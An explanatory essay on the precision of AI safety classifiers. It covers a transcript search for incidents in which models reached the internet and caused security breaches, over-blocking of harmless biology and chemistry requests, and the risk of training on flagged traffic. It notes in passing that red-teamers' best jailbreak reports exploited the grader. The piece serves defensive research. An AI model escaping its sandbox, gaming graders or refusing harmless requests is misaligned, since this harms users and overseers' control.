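Anthropic searched about 481 million internal transcripts for cases in which a model had gained access to the internet and caused a security incident. A first stage escalated 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found only the four incidents Anthropic already knew about. If each incident corresponded to one transcript, the first stage's precision was about one in 2.3 million, and the second stage had to rule out nearly every transcript it received.

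Some classifiers have low precision by design. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it blocked almost all biology requests and sent them to a less capable model. Anthropic calls the harmless requests that are blocked a "safety margin". It made this margin larger than for earlier models, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed that margin in August by rewriting the constitution to spell out more benign uses, generating new training data and retraining the classifier. In tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. If the new classifier still caught every harmful request that the old one caught, roughly 85% or more of the old classifier's flags were false positives.

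### Checking attacks from live traffic

Real attackers may write prompts that no generator would produce, which makes flagged traffic an attractive source of training data. But in the example of a million exchanges, 410 of the 500 flagged ones are harmless. If developers paired all 500 prompts with refusals, those 410 would teach the target model to refuse harmless requests. Many of these requests would probably come from chemists, biologists and students, since chemistry conversations had a much higher false-positive rate than ordinary traffic.

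A flag from a classifier with a wide safety margin means only that the request didn't look clearly safe. That is a reasonable basis for sending a user to a weaker model, but using such flags as training labels treats every request in the margin as harmful. If developers train the next classifier on those labels and give it a margin of its own, it will block even more harmless requests.

Many prompts from real attackers are also useless for training. Sharma and colleagues gave a random tenth of the queries from their testing programme to a version of Claude without safety training. Only about 16% produced answers that the automatic grader rated as harmful, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of the questions while trying to get past the classifiers. The most successful reports mainly exploited the grader, so some recorded successes may not have been real.

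The test that Sharma and colleagues recommend for generated attacks could also screen attacks from live traffic. It would remove prompts that can't get a harmful answer from any model, but it would keep harmless questions whose answers the grader misjudges, so people would still have to read those.

People could read the flagged exchanges at these volumes, since reading 500 at one minute each takes a little over eight hours. According to its description of its safeguards, Anthropic also runs more powerful classifiers offline to identify possible jailbreaks. Such a classifier could sort the flagged exchanges before people read them.

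Developers could look for the ten harmful exchanges the system missed in the example by running the more powerful classifier on the unflagged traffic too and having people read what it flags.
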